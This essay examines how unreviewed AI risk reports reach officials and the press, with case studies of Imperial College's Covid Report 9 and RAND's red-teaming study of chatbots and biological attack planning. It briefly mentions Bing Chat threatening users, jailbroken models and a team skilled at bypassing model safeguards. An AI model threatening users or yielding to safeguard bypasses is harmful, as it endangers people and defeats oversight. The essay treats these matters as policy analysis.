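# How the early release of expert AI risk reports shapes policy debate

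## How AI risk reports reach readers before peer review

An AI risk report is an expert assessment of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what governments or companies could do about it. The harms include AI helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and humans losing control of advanced systems. University researchers, AI companies, think tanks, government institutes and international panels write these reports. Legislators, civil servants and journalists read them, but few could check the technical work themselves.

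In much of science, a study counts as published only after peer review, in which a journal or conference weighs reports from independent specialists before accepting the manuscript. AI risk reports often reach officials and reporters before peer review. Authors who release early can defend the decision by citing the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on a risk before the evidence is clear and waiting until action may come too late.

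Many of these reports never go to a journal, so no peer-reviewed version will follow. A think tank that writes for a ministry has little reason to wait a year for an editor's decision, and a company that publishes a risk assessment alongside a new model is not seeking journal publication.

### What peer review checks

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which sets rules for science published by federal agencies, describes how peer review works. Reviewers look at the research design, the quality of the data collection, whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the analysis. They can spot omissions and push authors to admit uncertainty. Authors may still refuse the changes, and editors or officials make the final decision.

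Reviewers mostly read the work and do not redo it. According to the epidemiology commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, they seldom have the data or the software code, and would not have time to check them anyway. This matters for risk reports because the number in a headline often comes from an experiment or a model that no reviewer reran. Reviewers also cannot confirm a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

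Peer-reviewed papers still contain errors. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 papers accepted by two leading machine-learning conferences and one journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change how a reader interprets or uses the results. The team checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker missed two in five errors the researchers had planted, so the average is rough and quite possibly too low.

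Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of those conferences, sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 25.9% and 23.0% of the papers respectively, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Such conferences reject most submissions, so these disagreements affect a large share of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and the two disagree on 23, nearly half of each accepted list is missing from the other. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) says that a rerun would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

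The growth of the field seems to have made this worse. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the first-round ratings of 40,458 papers submitted to the 2027 edition of ICLR, another major AI conference, to simulate repeating the selection with new reviewers. In the simulation, 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 56% for 2023 and the 32% expected if papers were chosen at random. Better papers still did better, so acceptance remains some evidence of quality, but the difference between reviewed and unreviewed papers in this field is smaller than those labels suggest.

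Other checks have similar names to peer review but serve different purposes. In invited review, the authors or their organisation choose who comments. These reviewers may be as expert and as harsh as a journal's, but no outside editor picks them or decides whether the authors have answered their comments. A think tank's internal quality check adds a manager who can hold the text back, but who is also responsible for the organisation's deadlines and reputation. Government clearance mainly checks whether a text discloses secrets, contradicts policy or needs another department's agreement, so it can pass a report with weak methods or delay a sound one for months.

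The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses "peer review" to mean that an agency recruits specialists to examine its own draft. For the most influential assessments, the agency must publish the reviewers' names, their reports and its response, which is more than most journals disclose. OMB also warned against treating public comment as a substitute, because the best-informed specialists may not file a comment. Its rules don't directly cover studies by companies, nonprofits or universities unless an agency plans to disseminate them itself. They also don't prevent officials from reading a think tank's unreviewed report and forming a view.

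### The routes to an early reader

| Route | Who sees it first | Who can object | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint: a complete paper made public before peer review | Anyone | Anyone, once it is public | Possible, never owed |
| Interim report: an institution's account of a study still under way | Anyone | Anyone, in time to affect the final text | Promised |
| Circulated draft: an unfinished text sent out for comment | Readers whom the authors choose | Those readers, in private | Expected |
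| Exclusive: access for one news outlet before general release | One newsroom | Whomever the reporter consults | Usually the full report, soon after |
| Embargoed copy: access for several outlets that agree to hold their stories until a set time | Selected journalists | Specialists whom they consult in the meantime | Usually the same text, at the set time |
| Leak: a text that someone passes on without permission | Whoever receives it | The institution, after the fact | Uncertain |
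| Advance unedited version: a United Nations label for a text released before final editing | Delegates, and usually the public | Anyone, though mostly too late to change the substance | Expected, with editorial corrections |

Most computing preprints appear on arXiv, a free server run by Cornell University. Its volunteer moderators judge whether a submission is scholarly and belongs in its category, but they do not peer review it. Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, articles should be "complete final drafts". Critics can post a "comments-on" paper, to which the original authors may reply. Authors can also replace a paper with a new version under the same number, but journalists who covered the first version have no duty to cover the new one.

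Circulated drafts are harder for outsiders to follow because people argue over them in private. OMB's bulletin requires US agencies that send out a draft for peer review to attach a disclaimer that the draft "should not be construed to represent any agency determination or policy". The disclaimer must appear on every page if the draft is highly relevant to a pending decision. OMB also told agencies to discourage other bodies from using drafts under review, which implies that people do use them.

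Whether a report goes to the press as an exclusive or under embargo affects how much criticism gets into the first story. An embargo gives several reporters time to read the report and call specialists, and each knows that a rival may find a flaw they miss. An exclusive lets one newsroom decide how the report is first presented to the public, and the outside experts it quotes may not have read the report.

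A single report can take several of these routes. A draft might go to twenty invited readers in March, followed by a briefing for one newspaper in May and a public preprint the next day. Invited readers and the public would then see different first versions, which complicates any claim about the first version's effect.

### Why computing researchers post first

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which have fixed deadlines and low acceptance rates, and a rejected paper may wait months for its next chance. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, mostly academics in AI and human-computer interaction, about why they post papers before or during peer review. Thirteen mentioned visibility in a crowded field. Nine described preprinting as the norm; one had picked it up from her adviser without discussing it. Others feared that a rival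 would publish the same idea first, and used the posting date to prove they had it earlier. Seven complained that review was slow, and eleven complained that it was poor or too strict.

Only fifteen people were interviewed, seven of them doctoral students, so the interviews explain the motives better than they measure how common each one is. A researcher working on AI and law said that reviewers in each field kept sending his papers to the other, and that conferences had no place for three-page policy briefs, so he posted such work on arXiv and his own blog. Another pointed out that lawmakers often lack the journal subscriptions that universities pay for. Free posting gives lawmakers, who are among the intended readers of risk reports, immediate access.

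Ten of the same interviewees also worried about the lack of quality control, and one described "a lot of overclaiming" in unreviewed papers. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed venue. The share is probably lower for risk reports, since many are never submitted to one.

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of review articles were arriving every month, many of them easy to produce with language models, and that arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers are exempt, including studies of technology's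 effects on society. Other sections of arXiv may adopt the same rule.

Much writing about AI risk is survey or argument, which arXiv's computer science section now takes only after a journal or conference has accepted it. A team that measures what a model can do may still post at once, but one that reviews the literature on catastrophic risk or argues for licensing AI developers must wait for acceptance or post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository promptly offered Stanford authors a place to post such papers, and think tanks have their own websites. Authors who post elsewhere lose some standing, because in AI a paper on arXiv can itself confer status, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* notes. That article, from May 2026, covered a further arXiv measure, one-year bans for authors who submit AI-written text without checking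 it. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, objects that the October rule introduces the filter that the preprint server exists to avoid. He bases this on a model in which a reader knows only the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author is right, and can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Suppose a correct paper is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one does damage of 2. If checking takes effort equal to 0.2, the reader ignores authors with less than a 20% chance of being right, trusts those at 90% or more, and checks everyone in between. If the effort rises to 0.5, the reader checks only authors between 50% and 75%. Once it reaches two-thirds, the reader stops checking and uses reputation alone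 to decide whom to believe.

When papers become easier to write, readers' attention becomes scarcer because more papers compete for the same hours. Kuhle was writing about researchers and referees and has no data on officials, but a civil servant with an afternoon to brief a minister on a new preprint is in much the same position and may well judge it by who wrote it.

### What would count as an effect

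People who say that a report "shaped the debate" may mean any of four outcomes. For example, a hypothetical report warning that AI models could help amateurs make a dangerous virus gets attention if newspapers cover it and legislators bring it up in a hearing. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues people attend to but not necessarily what they conclude. The report affects framing if officials begin to describe AI mainly as a biosecurity problem, which makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. It changes the options under discussion if a consultation paper then includes mandatory testing of models for biological knowledge, which nobody had proposed before. It changes the text of a law or rule if a statute then requires that testing.

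Attention is by far the easiest of these to measure, which is one reason people so often use it as a proxy for the rest. But legislators can take nothing from a widely discussed report and still adopt a clause from a draft that no newspaper has covered.

If the statute passes six months after the report, the report may have caused it. But a frightening new model could have prompted both, or the ministry could have settled on the clause first and commissioned the report to support it. The report's authors may also have joined a debate that was already going their way. An explicit citation doesn't prove influence either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which surveys what political scientists know about such influence, describes a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment,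 the binding text did not change. The study's author argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. *Honest Brokers* also reports that the research commenters cited to US regulators was split almost evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles.

Other work in the same survey does find influence, especially by well-resourced businesses, so outside evidence can matter. But agreement between a report and a later rule is only weak evidence of influence on its own. The evidence is stronger when successive drafts of the rule show the report's wording entering the text, or when officials recorded why they changed it.

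Measuring the effect of early release also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same report had come out later, after review. If a ministry would have written the same clause after reading the same conclusions in a journal eight months later, then the report shaped the law, and the early release changed only when it was written.

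## The arguments for releasing early and for waiting

The usual wording of the evidence dilemma comes from a series of reports, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that measures governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence, however, could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap ahead. A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the danger of acting early, warning that early rules might do harm and that bad ones can become entrenched.

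The dilemma is about when to act, which is a different question from when to publish a report. An author who cites it to justify early release must also assume that officials will make a decision before a reviewed version could reach them, and that the draft would improve that decision. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve month by month while major laws take years. This difference in speed can support either early release or waiting. If a law takes three years to draft, its drafters can usually wait eight months for a review, unless the report is what prompts them to start.

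The stronger argument for early release is that a slow report can be out of date when it is published. Writing on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were well above those of any earlier system, including on a reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessment was written. The note relied on results that OpenAI itself had only just shared, and Bengio warned that nothing was yet public about o3's real-world capabilities.

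### The case for releasing early

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that people who benefit from delay exploit the demand for more evidence. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries promoted biased science to cast doubt on the harm from their products, then told legislators that there was too little evidence to act on. Casper and colleagues place a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. The two texts are strikingly similar, but this proves little about AI, because someone with honest doubts would use much the same words.

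Their better argument is that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure in a laboratory, which leaves out most effects on society. A record of safe operation can mislead too, as it did with the Challenger space shuttle, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

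Casper and colleagues argue that some rules need less evidence than others. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule quickly, because such a rule costs little and produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and record which governments had adopted them by February 2025. The United Kingdom had adopted one, a state institute that tests AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, and treats weak evidence as grounds for independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

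This suggests that the proper standard for releasing a draft early depends on what officials might do with it. An unreviewed experiment could reasonably prompt a reporting requirement that the government can repeal, but it would be a poor basis for banning a class of models. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already publicly reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and legislators were still slow to act, so the tobacco story doesn't show that researchers should publish sooner.

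Defenders of early release also say that open criticism works faster than a journal. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Epidemic interventions*, Imperial College London's model assumed that infections doubled every five days, while researchers at Manchester University put the figure for Europe closer to three. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial work, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the true figure for mid-March 2020 was probably between 3.7 and 4.2 days. The critics had therefore spotted a real problem within weeks, though their own estimate was too low. Journals could not have responded that quickly. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* introduces 20 articles on the evidence behind government advice from January to July 2020, but it was written after the year had ended.

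However, open criticism works only if qualified people read the report. Several expert groups were modelling the same epidemic, so they had good reason to read each other's work. There may be no qualified reader with a week free to review a 90-page preprint on AI and chemical weapons, and the authors may have withheld the details a critic would need because those details are dangerous.

Waiting for experts to agree also has drawbacks. On 11 February 2020, Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several groups and did not report a figure until after 1 March, a delay that Ferguson criticised in the same statement. If infections double every four days, they multiply about 27-fold in those 19 days. AI risks seldom grow that fast, so the same delay would usually do less harm. However,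 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts may keep disagreeing about long-range forecasts until events settle the question.

### The case for waiting

People tend to adjust too little from the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a draft reports that an AI system makes novices five times as likely to complete a step in growing a virus, and the reviewed version lowers that to one and a half times. An official who remembers the first figure may settle on three times. The official may also have built a budget or a speech around the first figure, which would make it harder to abandon.

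A correction is also less likely to reach people than the original claim. The press will cover a warning that AI could help terrorists, but it has little reason to cover a revision saying that AI could help them somewhat less than first reported. Nobody notifies readers of the first version when the second comes out, and some have changed jobs by then. A consultation paper that quoted the draft stays on the ministry's website.

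Selection can also exaggerate a risk. If ten teams measure the same risk with small samples, some will get a high estimate and some a low one by chance. If the highest estimate gets the headlines, the public sees an exaggerated figure even though every team was honest and competent. Peer review removes only part of this bias, because journal editors also favor striking results.

The early weeks of the pandemic fit some of these arguments better than others. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) examines 111 articles on pandemic modelling from the British press between January and March 2020. It describes how Ferguson's estimates of infections in China rose from an upper limit of about 4,000 to perhaps 100,000 later in January. The Guardian reported the increases, so these revisions did reach the public, perhaps because they made the story worse. In February,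 when reports of a 20% death rate were circulating, the Telegraph used Imperial's unreviewed work to explain why the real rate was probably much lower. If the modellers had not released that work, there would have been less evidence to set against the 20% figure.

Delaying a report to catch errors helps only if somebody finds them in the meantime. Journal reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so a wrong number can pass review and then influence the debate more than it would have in a preprint, because people trust reviewed work more.

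### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people read a draft, 15% of drafts have their main claim dropped in review, and a correction misses 80% of readers. The expected number of readers left with a dropped claim is 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 120.

That 120 is an average. In 85 cases out of 100 the claim survives and nobody is misled, but in each of the other 15 the authors withdraw the claim and 800 people go on believing it.

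Now suppose the alternative is that nobody is informed for a year. On average, early release gives 850 people a sound claim a year sooner. Another 30 read a wrong claim and then see the correction, and for simplicity they count as neither a gain nor a loss. Let *b* be the benefit of informing one reader a year early and *h* the harm of leaving one reader with a superseded claim. Early release is better if 850 × *b* is greater than 120 × *h*, which means that *h* is less than about seven times *b*. More generally, if *p* is the share of drafts whose main claim is superseded and *c* is the share of readers whom the correction reaches, early release is better when (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

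| Change to the example | Readers misled, per 1,000 | Readers soundly informed, per 1,000 | Early release wins if *h* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 850 | 7.1 × *b* |
| The correction reaches nobody | 150 | 850 | 5.7 × *b* |
| The correction reaches 60% | 60 | 850 | 14.2 × *b* |
| 40% of drafts lose their main claim | 320 | 600 | 1.9 × *b* |
| Drafts that lose their claim draw three times as many readers | 277 | 654 | 2.4 × *b* |

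The failure rate matters a great deal here, and researchers have measured it for preprints in some fields. The link between error and attention also matters a great deal. In the last row, 15% of drafts are wrong, as before, but they account for 35% of all reading. If alarming drafts are more likely both to be wrong and to spread, a low overall error rate is not very reassuring.

The ratio of *h* to *b* can outweigh all of this, and it varies from case to case. If no decision is due within the year, *b* is close to zero and the authors may as well wait. *b* is also smaller if officials already have other sources, as they usually do, because they would not be wholly uninformed without the draft. If a draft is mainly used to justify a licensing law that would be hard to repeal, *h* is large. If the legislature votes before the correction appears, the number of people the correction reaches makes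 no difference to the vote. Readers also differ in influence, since one of the 1,000 may be the person drafting the bill.

### Attempts at a middle course

Producing better evidence faster is one way to ease the choice between releasing early and waiting. In *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, and nineteen co-authors argued that governments should use policy to do this. They want incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure by companies to the public as well as to governments, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favour if-then rules, which settle in advance what a government will do if a given kind of evidence appears, and which people can agree on even if they disagree about whether the danger will ever arrive.

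This comes close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, although they had criticised a 2024 article by seventeen of the same twenty people. That article called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy", but they found its milestones too vague to use. They also reported that five of its authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The version in *Science* lists such ties. This is a modest argument for waiting, because journals commonly require disclosure and a web page may have none.

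If-then rules make the status of a draft more important. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once tests show that a model gives novices substantial uplift, meaning extra ability beyond what the internet and other sources would give them. The law then has to specify whose tests count and whether a preprint is enough. Otherwise, when a result comes out, the two sides will repeat the argument about evidence that the rule was supposed to prevent.

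In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the field has ways of generating evidence and some ways of synthesising it, but no established process for working out what experts agree on. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference pilot a standing working group, a track for papers that help build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. Suitable topics include which tests of AI systems are trustworthy and which thresholds should make a developer subject to a law.

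Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement by discussion and use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty. Governments review its summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes. He concedes that such a process tends to favour outcomes that experts can quantify, and so may understate extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

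There are other reasons to doubt the proposal. NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, which Bommasani thinks the conference can manage through its conflict-of-interest rules. Its two-committee tests showed that its reviewers often disagree. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, which is far too slow for a field that changes monthly. The proposal looks more useful for methods than for findings. If experts had already agreed on how to test for uplift, an official could judge a new preprint by whether it followed the agreed method, without waiting for a reviewer.

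*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state the uncertainties, watch the results and revise. This suits early release well, provided that institutions do revise, so a ministry that acts on a draft needs to make someone responsible for reading the final version.

### How a report can change a debate

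A committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has one front page, so a report that moves AI and biological weapons up the agenda moves other issues down. Two legislators who disagree about licensing developers may disagree just as firmly after the report appears, but both now spend more time on the subject.

Engelmann and colleagues treat a frame as a pairing of a problem with a response. The same feared attack can be described as amateurs getting dangerous instructions from a chatbot, which makes restricting the chatbot the obvious remedy, or as companies selling synthetic DNA without checking the buyer, which makes regulating the sellers the remedy. Experiments can test how much such wording changes people's preferences.

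*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the idea of an "evidence dilemma", quoting Bengio's report from five months earlier. The term suggests that policymakers must choose between acting and waiting, which can hide the option, favoured by Casper and colleagues, of acting to gather evidence.

Experts also differ in whether they narrow or widen the range of policy choices. Tran and colleagues draw on a distinction that the political scientist Roger Pielke made for disputes in which both values and facts are uncertain. An issue advocate narrows the choice by presenting evidence for one policy, while an honest broker widens it by presenting diverse views and more of the possible responses. Neither role is dishonest, and a good advocate may well be right. But readers can mistake one for the other, especially when a draft looks like a neutral assessment. They can't tell the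 two apart by counting citations, since an author can cite fifty papers in support of one option.

These claims have observable consequences.

| If this is right | One should find | It would count against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Early release helps with the evidence dilemma | Officials use a draft in a decision that came before the reviewed version | Officials read the draft and decide no sooner or differently |
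| Demands for evidence are a delaying tactic | Opponents raise the standard whenever new evidence meets the old one | Opponents accept a rule once a test they named comes out positive |
| Open criticism is a fast check | Outsiders find serious errors within weeks, and authors fix them | Most drafts attract no expert criticism |
| First claims anchor debate | Officials keep citing the first figure after a revision | Citations move to the new figure |
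| Corrections travel less far | Revisions get less coverage than first versions, even when they change the conclusion | Outlets that covered the first version also cover the revision |
| Alarming drafts get noticed | Among equally sound drafts, those with higher risk estimates get more coverage | Coverage follows the quality of the evidence |
| A report sets the agenda | Attention rises after release, relative to other issues | Attention was already rising at the same rate |
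| A report changes the framing | Officials take up its account of the problem, along with new remedies | Officials already described the problem that way |
| Its authors act as honest brokers | Officials consider more options afterwards | One option crowds out the rest |
| If-then rules or expert consensus offer a middle course | Officials settle in advance which evidence counts, then apply it to a new draft | Each new draft reopens the dispute about evidence |

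### Imperial College's Report 9

The best-known unreviewed risk report of recent times is the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published on 16 March 2020 and usually called Report 9. The team compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic and lower its peak, with suppression, which would shrink the epidemic by getting each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average. The team concluded that mitigation would exceed hospital capacity many times over and that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time".

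Imperial released the report at 5pm, just as Prime Minister Boris Johnson was announcing stricter measures. Schools closed to most pupils within a week, and a compulsory lockdown began on 23 March. Johnson had not mentioned Imperial's work in his speech, but Engelmann and colleagues found that the press almost unanimously credited the Imperial modellers with the change of policy. The Daily Mail wrote that their predictions had "forced the Government to U-turn dramatically". Only the Guardian acknowledged similar modelling from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

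The order of events makes it hard to credit the published report with so much influence. On 10 March Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of interventions to an adviser in the prime minister's office, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard on 22 November 2023. The same day Steven Riley, another Imperial modeller, sent colleagues a short paper arguing that mitigation would fail. On 13 March Ferguson asked the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) whether the health service could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios. According to his main witness statement to the Inquiry (2023), health service representatives clearly said no, which they had not done at SAGE before. He sent officials slides comparing the two strategies on 14 March, and believes that senior ministers saw them the next morning. He thinks the government had essentially made its decision by the time the report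 came out.

Ferguson has reason to spread the responsibility for the lockdown, since critics have blamed him for it, but dated emails and minutes support much of the sequence he describes. He also says SAGE changed its advice partly because new hospital data showed the epidemic was further along than anyone had thought. According to the BBC's Pym, the inquiry's report found that containment had failed by 12 March and that the experts had not advised a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Meanwhile, newspapers had spent days asking why Britain was not following Italy into lockdown.

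Unreviewed modelling probably influenced the decision, but mainly through drafts, emails and slides that the public could not see. Report 9 was released at the same hour that Johnson announced the shift, too late to have caused it. The release may have helped people accept the new measures, and it gave the press a simple explanation for them. It did not set the agenda, because the pandemic was already the main item. The frame changed from managing the timing of a single peak to keeping hospitals from collapsing, but Riley's paper and the reporting from Italy had started that change before Report 9 appeared.

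In Pielke's terms, the sentence about the only viable strategy is issue advocacy. Ferguson accepts that it "clearly proposes a policy strategy", but he says the report's main purpose was to teach readers the difference between the two approaches. He had earlier avoided pressing for suppression, partly because he thought scientific advisers should not determine policy. Riley disagreed with him about how far advisers should go. The report did warn of profound social and economic effects and said suppression might not succeed in the long term.

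A reviewer might have asked for more runs with different assumptions, which Ferguson says the team lacked time to do, but no reviewer in March 2020 had the data to correct the assumptions that later proved wrong. Ferguson lists several of these. The team treated children as no less likely than adults to catch the virus, and so probably overestimated the effect of closing schools. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, against about 3% in the first wave. It also overestimated how long patients would stay in intensive care. Ferguson says none of these errors changes the conclusion that mitigation would have overwhelmed the hospitals, and the London School group reached very similar results with a simpler model.

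The harm caused by delay is just as disputed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summed up the inquiry's report as "too little, too late". The report cited modelling in which a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that this treats speculative modelling as historical fact, according to Johnston's *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026). The figure came from Ferguson's team, so anyone who uses it to show that waiting caused deaths is relying on the same modellers whose early report is in dispute.

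## A RAND study of AI and biological attacks, before and after its final results

RAND, a nonprofit US think tank, released an interim report from its study of chatbots and biological weapons on 16 October 2023 and the final results on 25 January 2024. The interim report became known as a warning that chatbots could help terrorists, and the final results became known as the finding that they could not.

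### The interim report and its headlines

The interim report described a red-teaming experiment, in which researchers played the part of attackers. Its preliminary findings were that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had given guidance that "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack", but had not produced explicit instructions for making a weapon. The evidence was a handful of worrying answers from the chat logs. The report had no results yet on whether a team with a chatbot would plan any better than a team with a search engine.

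In its summary, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, RAND acknowledged that "the operational impact is a subject for future research". In its newsletter the next day, RAND called the study preliminary and said it "remains to be seen" whether existing models posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online.

Other wording in the report was more alarming. After describing a cult whose biological attack had failed for lack of knowledge, the report said that AI "may contain the capability to swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps". The final version omits "swiftly" and says only that "there is concern" that AI may have this capability.

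Some press coverage went much further than RAND. Dark Reading's headline, *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack*, is stronger than anything in RAND's summary, and the article opens by saying that jailbroken models (those whose safeguards a user has bypassed) can provide "in-depth, accurate instructions" for acts of mass destruction. RAND had said the models gave no explicit instructions, and it had not yet reported any expert scores for accuracy. Other outlets were more careful. Impakter quoted the caveat that the findings did not yet give a full understanding of the real-world impact. TechRound, retelling a Guardian story, mentioned the lack of explicit instructions.

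Public criticism came within three weeks. On 2 November Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that an LLM might save someone a little time over a search engine but would not do the hard laboratory work, according to DailyAI. The final results supported his comparison with search engines for the models of the time. The study tested only planning, so it did not address his claim about laboratory work.

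### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two weeks after the interim report, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later. The order required companies with the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. No public document shows that the interim report changed either the order or the summit, though the timing suggests it may have.

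RAND did help shape the order in another way, by contributing to its drafting. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND demanding that it explain its role. His letter is partisan, and in much of it he accuses RAND of supporting censorship. But he also cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety testing. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

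Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, almost four weeks before the interim report came out. Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the biology study, so he may have told officials about the work in progress, but that would have had little to do with the interim report's publication. Cruz criticised two other RAND publications but did not mention the biology study.

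Biological weapons were already on the policy agenda. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told senators that within a few years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit covered many dangers and named a loss of trust in the technology as the overarching one. The clearest documented link between the study and the order is in RAND's final report, which cites the order as a reason such research was needed.

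### The final results

The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, supplied the missing comparison. The main experiment had 12 teams of three people. RAND wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each one to three teams. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, either LLM A or LLM B. RAND assigned this access at random. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

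Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans. They gave each plan one score for its biology and another for its operations, on a scale from 1 (could not work) to 9 (no flaws). The study combined the two scores as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. Scores of 3 and 3 give 3.0, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2. The specialists first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer explained their reasons, then the highest scorer did the same, and everyone scored the plan again after the discussion.

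| Access | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | 0.12 higher | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | 0.56 lower | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 8 | 3.30 | 0.22 lower | 0.64 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. No plan scored in the range that the specialists called satisfactory.

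RAND ran three more teams on one of the scenarios, for a total of 15. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of the 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. That score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four specialists scored the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the team's result also seems to have come from careful reading of published research and hardly at all from the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had an LLM.

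The final report had no more peer review than the interim one. Its acknowledgments list several reviewers, most of them RAND staff or adjuncts, so the review was by invitation. RAND added data between October and January, so we can learn little from this case about what a journal's referees would have caught.

### What twelve teams can show

A non-significant result may mean that the models made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The second possibility is serious here because one group had only four teams and the other had eight. The 12 published scores imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore could not rule out a loss of about 1.2 points or a gain of about 0.8, which would be an improvement of more than a fifth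 on an average of 3.52.

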